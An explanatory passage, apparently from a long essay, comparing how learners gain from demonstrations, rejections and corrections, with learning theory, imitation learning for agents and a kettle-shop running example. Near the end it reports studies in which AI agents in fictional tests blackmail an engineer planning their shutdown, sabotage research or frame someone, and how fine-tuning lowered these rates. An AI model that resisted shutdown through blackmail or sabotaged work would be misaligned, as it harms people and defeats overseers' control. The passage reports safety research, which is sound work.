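times that of the best rule in the class, and Mansouri and Ben-David prove that no learner can guarantee a smaller multiple. If 5% of drafts are acceptable, the multiple is 19. A class whose best rule is wrong about 0.1% of drafts would then guarantee an error of only about 1.9%. If the shop knows α, this penalty disappears. It could estimate α by having the clerk grade a random batch of drafts, but that would also produce labelled negatives.

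### When the unlabelled cases are imperfect

In practice, the unlabelled cases often come from the wrong source. Lee and colleagues give the example of searching for genes that cause disease. The known positives come from specialised studies, while the unlabelled examples may include all known genes, many of them irrelevant to the disease. Reliable negatives are scarce because a gene that looks harmless under one condition may be harmful under another.

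Their result replaces a perfect sample of future cases with a reference distribution D that is allowed to differ from the true distribution D\*. For every set of cases S, it requires

D\*(S) ≤ (1/σ) · D(S)^(1/q),

where σ is between 0 and 1 and q is at least 1. In words, anything that is common in use can't be too rare in the reference. If half of the reference cases are genuine and the other half are junk, the condition holds with σ = 1/2 and q = 1, whatever the junk is. But a type of case that occurs in use and never in the reference violates it.

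Under this condition, every class with a finite VC dimension becomes learnable from positives and unlabelled reference cases. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed from each source is on the order of

(VC + log(1/δ)) / (εσ)^(2q),

where VC is the VC dimension. At an error rate of 5% with the half-junk reference, the denominator multiplies the sample size by 1,600. Under ordinary learning with both labels, the corresponding factor is 1/ε, or 20. The figures leave out constants, so they aren't sample sizes, but they suggest how much extra data a learner may need to make up for poor unlabelled cases and missing negatives. Under further assumptions about the reference, Lee and colleagues bring the cost back down to about the ordinary level.

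Choosing the rule that accepts the fewest reference cases no longer works. If the right rule accepts most of the junk, a wrong rule that rejects the junk may accept fewer reference cases, even if it also accepts many cases that really are bad. Lee and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure about 1/ε times. Each round concentrates on the region where the previous rule might still be wrong, and the final learner accepts only cases that the rules from every round accept.

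For the kettle shop, the result means that the system's own ungraded drafts could provide much of the information that rejections provide. The drafts take almost no effort to produce, while each rejection takes the clerk's time. However, the drafts would have to include the kinds of bad reply that the system will later need to recognise.

### When the answer must have a particular form

The method of Lee and colleagues outputs an intersection of several hypotheses, which may not belong to the original class. A learner is called proper if it always outputs a member of the class. Requiring a proper learner changes which classes can be learned from positive examples alone, though not which can be learned from both kinds of example. This is because the closure of the positive examples, the intersection of all hypotheses that contain them, is often not in the class. For half-planes, for example,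 the closure of a set of points is a polygon, not a half-plane.

Natarajan showed that a proper learner that may never accept a bad case needs a class that contains its own closures, and conjectured that the same is true of proper learners that may make a few such mistakes. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) disproved the conjecture with a small example. The possible concepts are {1}, {2}, and every set {1, 2, i} where i is 3 or more. If a learner has seen many 1s and 2s but nothing else, the natural answer is {1, 2}, which isn't on the list. The learner can instead answer {1, 2, i}, with i picked at random from a thousand numbers. Any given wrong number then has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of being included, so the expected share of cases that the learner wrongly accepts is at most 0.1%.

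This learner relies on random choices. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) proves that the standard axioms of mathematics can't always settle whether a proper learner can learn a class without them. For one class with a VC dimension of only 2, a learner that makes random choices succeeds, but the axioms neither prove nor disprove that a proper learner without random choices exists. This difficulty arises only with extremely large infinite sets of cases. The paper gives a complete answer for sets whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, such as emails and other texts.

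### Finding the exact rule

All these results allow a small error rate. In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked instead whether a learner could identify a language exactly. In his game, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan later adapted, the learner sees an endless list of the language's sentences. The list can be in any order and contain repeats, as long as every sentence eventually appears. The learner may never know that it has settled on the right language.

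If a guess is too small, the list will eventually include a sentence that it excludes. But no sentence on the list can contradict a guess that is too large, because the larger language includes them all. Suppose the shop may or may not have a maximum length for replies, and the system sees only acceptable replies. If it guesses that there is no maximum when the real limit is 300 words, no acceptable reply will contradict the guess. One rejected reply of 301 words that was fine in every other way would show that the guess is wrong.

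The system could be cautious and always guess that the limit is the length of the longest reply so far. This works if a limit exists, because a reply of the maximum length will eventually appear. If there is no limit, the system will keep raising its guess forever.

No cleverer strategy works both when the shop has a length limit and when it has none. An opponent can show only replies of up to 100 words until the system guesses a limit of 100, which it must eventually do because that may be the right answer. The opponent then adds replies of 101 words until the system guesses 101, and so on. Every length eventually appears, so the shop has no limit, but the system keeps guessing finite limits and never settles on the right answer.

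In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which lists of languages a learner can identify from positive examples alone. Each language must have a finite set of telltale sentences that no proper subset of that language on the list fully contains. A rule that sets no maximum reply length has no such set, because any finite collection of replies has a longest one and so also fits a rule with that length as its maximum.

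If the system can tolerate a few errors, the same problem is easy. Given 59 random good replies, it can accept any reply that meets the shop's other requirements and is no longer than the longest of the 59. It will never accept a reply that is too long, and with at least 95% probability, it will wrongly reject at most 5% of good replies for their length. The examples still won't show whether the shop has a length limit, but the system will seldom need that information.

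The opposite can happen with half-planes. Suppose each candidate half-plane includes its boundary line, and all coordinates and coefficients are rational numbers. Any point on the boundary is then a telltale, because every smaller candidate inside that half-plane excludes it. A learner with an endless list of positive examples can eventually identify the right half-plane, even though no fixed number of random positive examples guarantees a low error rate for every candidate.

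A learner given negative examples as well as positive ones can identify the right language exactly from any list numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, provided that every possible sentence eventually appears, correctly labeled as in or out of the language. The learner guesses the first language on the list that fits all the labels so far. Every wrong language before the right one either includes a sentence it shouldn't or leaves out one it should include, so some label eventually rules it out.

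### Detecting false outputs and avoiding them

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applies Gold's model to a program that checks a language model for false statements. The program receives an endless list of true statements and can check whether the language model would produce any given statement. It must eventually determine correctly whether everything the language model can produce is true. The paper proves that this is possible for a list of candidate "worlds", each with its own set of true statements, exactly when a learner could identify the right world from true statements alone.

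The word limit shows why. Suppose a system sometimes writes replies of every length, and a checker that sees only acceptable replies has to decide whether any of the system's replies are too long. If the checker keeps seeing acceptable replies of no more than 100 words, it must eventually conclude that the system makes mistakes, since 100 may be the limit. The opponent can then add 101-word replies until the checker reaches the same conclusion again, and so on with longer replies. If the shop has no limit, this can continue forever, and the checker will keep accusing a system that makes no mistakes.

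When the list also includes false statements labelled as false, the checker can always succeed. It can assume that the model makes no false statements until it finds one labelled false that the model would produce. If the model has a fault, such a statement must eventually appear, and otherwise none ever will.

Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training models on human feedback. The result shows that negatives can supply something positives alone cannot. But it assumes that every possible statement eventually gets a correct label, whereas human raters judge a tiny fraction of what a model could produce. The theorem also sets no limit on how long the checker may take, so a company can't use it to work out how many labelled errors to collect.

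Producing valid outputs is easier than checking them. A system that sees only good replies can obey a length limit without knowing whether there is one, by never writing a reply longer than the longest it has seen. This rules out longer replies even when they would be valid, much as Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator may have to narrow its range.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, ask whether a generator can avoid invalid outputs and still be able to produce every valid one it hasn't seen. They prove that, for most lists of languages, a large class of generators, including models that predict one token at a time, cannot do this from positive examples alone. With labelled negative examples, it becomes possible for every countable list. A shop that wants only safe, ordinary replies can therefore manage without negative examples much more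 easily than one that wants its system to be able to give any reply the clerk might approve.

### A handful of bad cases and thousands of good ones

Developers who monitor AI systems for misbehaviour usually have plenty of examples of acceptable conduct and very few of the conduct they want to catch. Tyagi and Heimersheim studied this situation with probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. They trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty using a handful of examples that contained the target and up to thousands that didn't.

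With between one and ten examples of the target, probes generally did better when trained with many ordinary examples than with equal numbers of both kinds. Adding target examples written by a language model could help about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probes worse. Probes on larger models needed fewer real examples.

In the title's phrase "handful of positive examples", "positive" means the misbehaviour to be detected. The probes used thousands of examples of good behaviour and at least one of misbehaviour, so the phrase is not evidence that a few examples of good behaviour are enough.

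## Whether demonstrations and rejections cover the situations the learner will meet

The guarantees in the last section assume that the examples come from the same mix of cases that the learner will face later. A learner that works in several steps can break this assumption itself, because each step changes the situation it faces next. Suppose the kettle shop's system now handles whole cases, from looking up the order and checking the guarantee to questioning the customer and issuing the refund. The clerk's demonstrations show how to continue after opening the right order. If the system opens the wrong one, the demonstrations don't show how to recover, because the clerk was never in that situation.

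Verdicts on the system's own cases do cover wrong orders, because the system opens them. But when the clerk rejects a case that took thirty steps, the system doesn't learn which step was wrong or what it should have done instead.

### How small errors compound

If a system has a 1% chance at each step of leaving the situations its training examples cover, the chance that it leaves them at some point in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If it always recovers at once, it is outside those situations for an average of one step in 100. If it never recovers, the average is 37 steps, because after an early mistake it stays outside them for all the remaining steps.

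The time spent off course also grows faster than the length of the task. Without recovery, the same system spends an average of 0.53 steps off course in a 10-step task and 1.97 in a 20-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples that time. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from a general version of this result, which two of the three had proved earlier. A learner that errs with probability ε in the situations an expert reaches can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps.

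Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first imitates the expert's demonstrations. It then attempts the task itself, and for each situation it reached, the expert supplies the action the expert would have taken. The learner retrains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. In tests, DAgger did better than earlier methods both at steering a car in a racing game, with a human expert, and at playing Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert.

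Under DAgger, the extra loss over T steps is roughly uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Opening the wrong order adds a step or two, because the clerk can close it again, but a refund sent to the wrong customer may be impossible to undo. If a single mistake can ruin the whole task, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain imitation.

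In DAgger, the situations come from the learner, but the expert's answers are still positive examples because each one shows an acceptable action. Compounding errors are therefore a reason to collect some demonstrations outside the expert's own runs, not a reason to teach by rejection.

### Corrections for language-model agents

A language model that works as an agent runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next, often for dozens of turns. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far such agents drift from the expert they imitate. Their two student models had learned to fix software from the runs of a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran the students and the expert 50 times each on the same ten problems. At each turn, they converted the history of every run into a list of numbers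 representing its content, then calculated how far the students' histories were from the expert's. The distance dipped slightly in the first ten turns, rose sharply until about turn 30 and continued to rise after that.

To correct the drift, they let the student start a task and had the expert take over at a random turn. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the expert took over and fixed it. They kept only the runs whose final code passed its tests, and trained the student on the expert's part. Training on 3,000 full demonstrations raised the larger student's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, from 31.2% to 36.0%. Training instead on 961 corrected runs and 961 full demonstrations raised it to 39.0%. In early experiments the mixture beat either kind alone, so full demonstrations seem to supply something the corrections lack.

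Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original method. Either the student or the teacher acts at each turn, and the teacher acts less often as training proceeds. The teacher supplies its preferred action at every turn, even when the student acts. They trained two students, one with four billion parameters and one with eight billion, and tested them on 466 of the SWE-bench problems.

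| Training | Solved by 4B student | Solved by 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Full demonstrations | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Matching the teacher's token probabilities on the student's own runs | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Teacher finishes runs that the student starts | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The reinforcement learning results are weak evidence against verdicts, because that training used 293 problems, compared with 2,338 for the other methods, and both students started with low pass rates.

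Corrections might also outperform full demonstrations only because they use more of the teacher's time. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tests this by counting everything the teacher model produces, including output the researchers later discard. The student first learns from some full demonstrations. The teacher then continues some of the student's unfinished runs, and the student retrains on both the demonstrations and these continuations. The table compares the result with the best result from full demonstrations alone.

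| Test | Gain in accuracy | Saving in teacher cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions by searching Wikipedia | 0.5 points | 20% |
| Coding on a command line | 5.4 points | 83% |
| Household tasks in a text game | 1.1 points (could be chance) | 5% |

A few steps from the teacher were usually enough. On the coding tasks, having the teacher continue for three steps instead of one raised the score by 7.8 points and the cost by 11%. A single correct step may not show the student how to recover.

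The researchers also tried sending the teacher only the runs the student had failed, and keeping the continuations that succeeded. This cut the teacher's cost by 30% on the search questions and 42% on the household tasks. Accuracy fell by 0.5 and 1.4 points respectively, though the second drop could be chance. The student never trained on the rejections, which were used to direct the teacher to the cases where a demonstration was most needed.

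Human teachers may find such corrections harder to give. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) explains that when control constantly switches between a robot and an expert, the system oscillates and the expert struggles to provide useful corrections. One variant lets the expert decide when to take over, but relies on the expert to keep those corrections close to what the robot would encounter on its own.

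*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) examines another common approach, in which the robot carries out several actions before it makes another decision. If a robot performs 100 actions in batches of ten, it makes only ten decisions. If each decision has a 1% risk of taking the robot out of familiar situations, the chance of this happening at least once falls from 63% to 9.6%. However, a batch of ten actions may be harder to get right than a single action, and the robot can't react to anything that happens during the batch.

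### Finding the fault in a rejected output

Suppose a run of 100 steps fails because of one bad step, and each step is equally likely to be the bad one. Identifying it takes log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, while a pass-or-fail verdict on the run carries at most one bit. If there were twenty plausible replacements for the step and only one was right, finding the right one would take another 4.3 bits. A learner can identify the bad step by combining verdicts, since that step will appear more often in failures than in successes, but this takes many runs.

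A teacher who can judge unfinished work could find the fault much faster. If the clerk checks whether the run was still on track at step 50, then at step 25 or 75, and so on, seven checks are enough. But unfinished work can be hard to judge. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) notes that many of an agent's actions prove right or wrong only later, when a tool responds or the task succeeds or fails. Its teacher therefore looks for the mistake after seeing the whole run. The method also filters out the teacher's own errors, whereas DAgger treats everything the teacher supplies as correct.

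Feedback can give more information than a yes or no without being a full demonstration. Suppose the system writes a good 100-word reply, except that it promises a refund of £95 instead of £35.

| What the clerk provides | Does it locate the fault? | Does it show what to do instead? |
|---|---|---|
| A rejection | No | No |
| A mark under "£95" | Yes | No |
| The same reply with "£95" changed to "£35" | Yes | Yes |
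| A preference for another draft | Only if the drafts differ in one place | Only if the other draft is acceptable |

If the clerk corrects only the fault in a reply, the original and the corrected version give the system a near miss and a positive example that differ in one respect, which is the comparison Winston's program required. If the clerk also rewrites the greeting and shortens the second paragraph, the new reply is still good, but the system can no longer identify what made the original unacceptable.

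*Unearthing Gems from Stones* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these forms on a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, which answered 2,069 mathematics problems 32 times each. For the method in the last row of the table, two other AI models first checked every step of the wrong answers, and training halved the penalty on steps that both marked correct.

| What the model learned from | Average score on four tests |
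|---|---|
| No further training | 66.09 |
| Its right answers only | 64.64 |
| Pairs of a right and a wrong answer | 65.83 |
| Verdicts on whole answers | 67.44 |
| Verdicts, with correct steps marked in the wrong answers | 68.45 |

Marking the correct steps took extra work and added only one point. The model already got 78% of these attempts right, so its correct answers contained little that was new to it. Yang and colleagues suspect that these answers were also worse than the solutions the model originally learned from.

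Even the judges had trouble locating faults. One approved 55% of the text in the wrong answers and the other approved 32%, but only 22% was approved by both. Using only the steps both approved gave a slightly better average on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems than relying on either judge alone.

### When failed solutions work as demonstrations

In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues trained one copy of a model to imitate 19,000 worked solutions with correct final answers, and another to imitate 19,000 solutions to the same problems with incorrect final answers. The solutions came from a collection produced by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. The scores below are percentages on two years of the AIME competition. The comparison model is the standard version of the same model, which its developers trained to follow instructions.

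| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | 10.00 | 13.33 |
| Trained on incorrect solutions | 41.67 | 34.00 |
| Trained on correct solutions | 52.75 | 39.42 |

Imitating failed solutions produced about three-quarters of the gain that imitating successful ones did. The failed solutions were long, and a wrong final answer doesn't make every step wrong. In one the researchers analysed, a model had to add up the multiples of 7 between 100 and 200. It correctly found fourteen, from 105 to 196, but then added 105 and 196 to get 299 instead of 301, which gave a total of 2,093. It detected a conflict, added the numbers one by one, and got the right total of 2,107. A few lines later, it repeated the mistake and returned to 2,093.

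This solution sets up a sum properly and checks the answer by a second method, but it contains an arithmetic error. For a learner that imitates it, the solution is a negative example of a correct answer but mostly a positive example of how to work on a problem. The label "negative" therefore depends on which rule the teacher has in mind and how much of the output the label covers. It fits a one-word answer much better than a solution of several thousand words.

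The training raised the probability of the failed solutions, so it used them as demonstrations. The result therefore does not show that models learn well from rejections. The solutions were useful because a much stronger model had written them. Penalising them might have taught the model being trained something else, or discouraged it from checking its work.

Labelling a whole output "positive" can be just as misleading. When Lauffer and colleagues trained their larger student on its own part of the corrected runs as well as the expert's, its score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, close to its starting score. All of those runs had succeeded, but the student's part included the wandering that the expert had to repair. The smaller student showed no such effect. In some runs, an agent had repeated the same action or read files repeatedly before succeeding. These made up less than 4% of the larger student's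 training runs, yet leaving them in lowered its score to 36.4%.

### Good and bad demonstrations together

Some teachers have complete recordings of both good and bad behaviour, such as careful driving and unsafe lane changes. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, developed a method that learns from both at once. It minimises

D(d‖d_good) − α D(d‖d_bad)

where d describes how often the learner takes each action in each situation, d_good and d_bad describe the same for the two sets of recordings, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The learner moves towards the good behaviour and away from the bad, and α sets the weight of the bad.

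If each case involves only one decision and α is less than 1, the solution gives every action a probability proportional to

(d_good / d_bad^α)^(1/(1 − α)).

Suppose the kettle system has recordings of how good and bad clerks begin a guarantee claim, and α is 0.5.

| First action | Good clerks | Bad clerks | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a photograph | 50% | 10% | 85.6% |
| Send a replacement | 40% | 40% | 13.7% |
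| Promise a refund at once | 10% | 50% | 0.7% |

With the bad recordings, the system gives immediate refunds much less often than the good clerks did. It also sends far fewer replacements, even though good and bad clerks sent them equally often, because asking for a photograph distinguishes the good clerks more clearly. As α approaches 1, the system asks for a photograph almost every time.

Hoang and colleagues prove that the problem is convex if α is at most 1, so a search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. To keep this guarantee, which fails above 1, the good examples must count for at least as much as the bad ones. The good examples also determine which actions are possible, because the formula gives zero probability to anything the good clerks never did. The bad examples change how often the system takes each of the remaining actions.

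The method reportedly beat earlier ones consistently on standard imitation tests. But it uses only recordings, so the learner never tries the task and can't find out which unfamiliar situations it will reach.

### Turning "not this" into a set of permitted actions

Robots that follow spoken or written instructions have particular trouble with exclusions. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, give the example of a robot that hands someone a knife when asked for any tool except the knife. In simulation, π0.5, one of the models they tested, succeeded on 92.8% of ordinary instructions but only 2.6% of instructions with an exclusion.

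Their solution connects each exclusion to things the robot can already do. For "place any food except the chips on the plate", they list the permitted instructions, such as placing the hamburger or the fries, and the excluded one, placing the chips. They then add small layers to the model and train them so that the original instruction produces nearly the same internal response as a permitted one. The training concentrates on the parts of the image where responses to the permitted and excluded instructions differ most. It uses the robot's existing recordings and needs no new demonstrations of obeying exclusions.

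Success on instructions with exclusions rose to 88.45%, almost the same as the 88.60% the model reached when trained on demonstrations of those instructions. On a physical robot, success rose from 12.4% to 88.8% across five household tasks. Two other robot models improved less, to 57.75% and 63.30% in simulation, and remained well below the versions trained on direct demonstrations.

The method works because someone can list the options that remain after an exclusion. With three foods on a table, ruling out the chips leaves two actions, and the robot has already practised both. Rejecting an email, by contrast, leaves an enormous number of other possible emails, most of them bad. The robots also trained on the kinds of exclusion used in the tests, so the results don't show whether they could follow a new kind.

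### Text that a model has seen only with a penalty

A penalty can also teach a model something the teacher wanted to keep out. To make an output less likely, the model may have to store information about that output, which it may later use in a different situation.

In a 2023 experiment, a small language model, Pythia-160M, learned to avoid a set of random passwords whenever the prompt began with "regular". It then learned to produce 95% of those passwords when the prompt began with "reverse". The model was trained on the other 5% only through examples that penalised them. After "reverse", it still gave each token of these passwords a probability about 13% higher than chance, on average. This makes a 16-token password roughly seven times as likely as it would be by chance, which is still far too unlikely for anyone to recover it this way.

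The effect also depended on an artificial setup. The researchers had to freeze half of the network while the model memorised the passwords, and train the model to reveal most of the penalised text. The experiment shows that such leaks can happen, but it doesn't show that they are common. A direct test would penalise invented customer addresses during a large model's ordinary training, then check whether the model assigns them a higher probability than addresses it has never seen. Until such a test is done, the kettle shop would do better to replace the real addresses in its rejected emails with invented ones.

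### Which lessons carry over to new situations

No set of examples can include every situation, so it also matters how far the learner generalizes from the examples it has seen. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, after Anthropic found that its models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. These tests give a model acting as an agent a strong goal and an unethical way to pursue it, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. The researchers attribute much of the problem to a gap in coverage, because nearly all the relevant safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary conversations, without the tools that an agent uses.

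They tried to fix this by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of good examples. The misbehaviour rate in the table is the average across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in dilemmas like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
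| More of these | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

For the second row, the researchers removed every example in which the AI misbehaved, but the remaining examples helped only a little. The model may have learned little from them. If it already behaved well in 78% of such dilemmas, another example of good behaviour would supply only 0.36 bits of information about how to act. For the third row, the researchers told the model to consider matters such as honesty and human oversight while it wrote the examples, then removed those instructions before training. The AI made the same choice as before but explained it more fully.

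The advice examples generalized best. The AI itself never faces the dilemma in them, yet they matched the results of 28 times as much text that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on them also did better in a broader automated audit. The larger sets of test-like examples improved scores on the tests they resembled but did not improve the audit results as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern. After training on test-like dilemmas, it almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

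The quality of the responses mattered at least as much as the choice of situation, so it would be too simple to conclude that distant examples teach better than close ones. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, worse than with either set of test-like examples.

In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The model also improved faster on the tests when the researchers added tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations, even though the conversations never required the tools.

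Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about how they should behave, then fine-tuned them on demonstrations. They found that two models fine-tuned on identical demonstrations could adopt different values, depending on the documents they had read. The kettle system's ten emails were similarly ambiguous, because they fit both a generous rule and a narrow one. A learner can use written reasons to work out which rule the examples illustrate.

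These comparisons don't settle whether positive or negative examples work better, because all the demonstrations showed good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues mention that reinforcement learning on the same dilemmas had similar effects, but they don't compare it with demonstrations using equal resources.

### Comparing equal hours of a teacher's work

The fairest existing comparison, *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, measures the cost of a teacher that is a model. Reading is cheap for such a teacher, because companies typically charge a quarter or a fifth as much for each token a model reads as for each token it writes, and much less still for text it has recently read. A person correcting step 30 of someone else's work must first understand the first 29 steps, which can take as long as doing the whole task. Corrections could therefore waste a human teacher's time even if they save money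 with an AI teacher.

Researchers could compare the methods for human teachers by giving several groups of clerks the same number of paid hours, including reading time. One group would write full demonstrations, one would accept or reject the system's own cases, and others would mark errors, correct them or choose between two drafts. Another group would write fewer demonstrations but explain the reasons for each. The researchers would then train a separate copy of the same system on each group's work.

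The researchers would then test every copy on ordinary cases, on cases that begin just after one of the system's own mistakes, and on types of request that no clerk had handled. If demonstrations worked best on ordinary cases but corrections worked best after mistakes, coverage would explain the difference. If rejections worked best even after mistakes, the system must already have been able to recover and needed only to learn when to. The researchers should repeat the test with a system that starts at a 5% pass rate and one that starts at 90%. They should also include some irreversible actions, since a correction can't help a customer whose refund has already gone to someone else.
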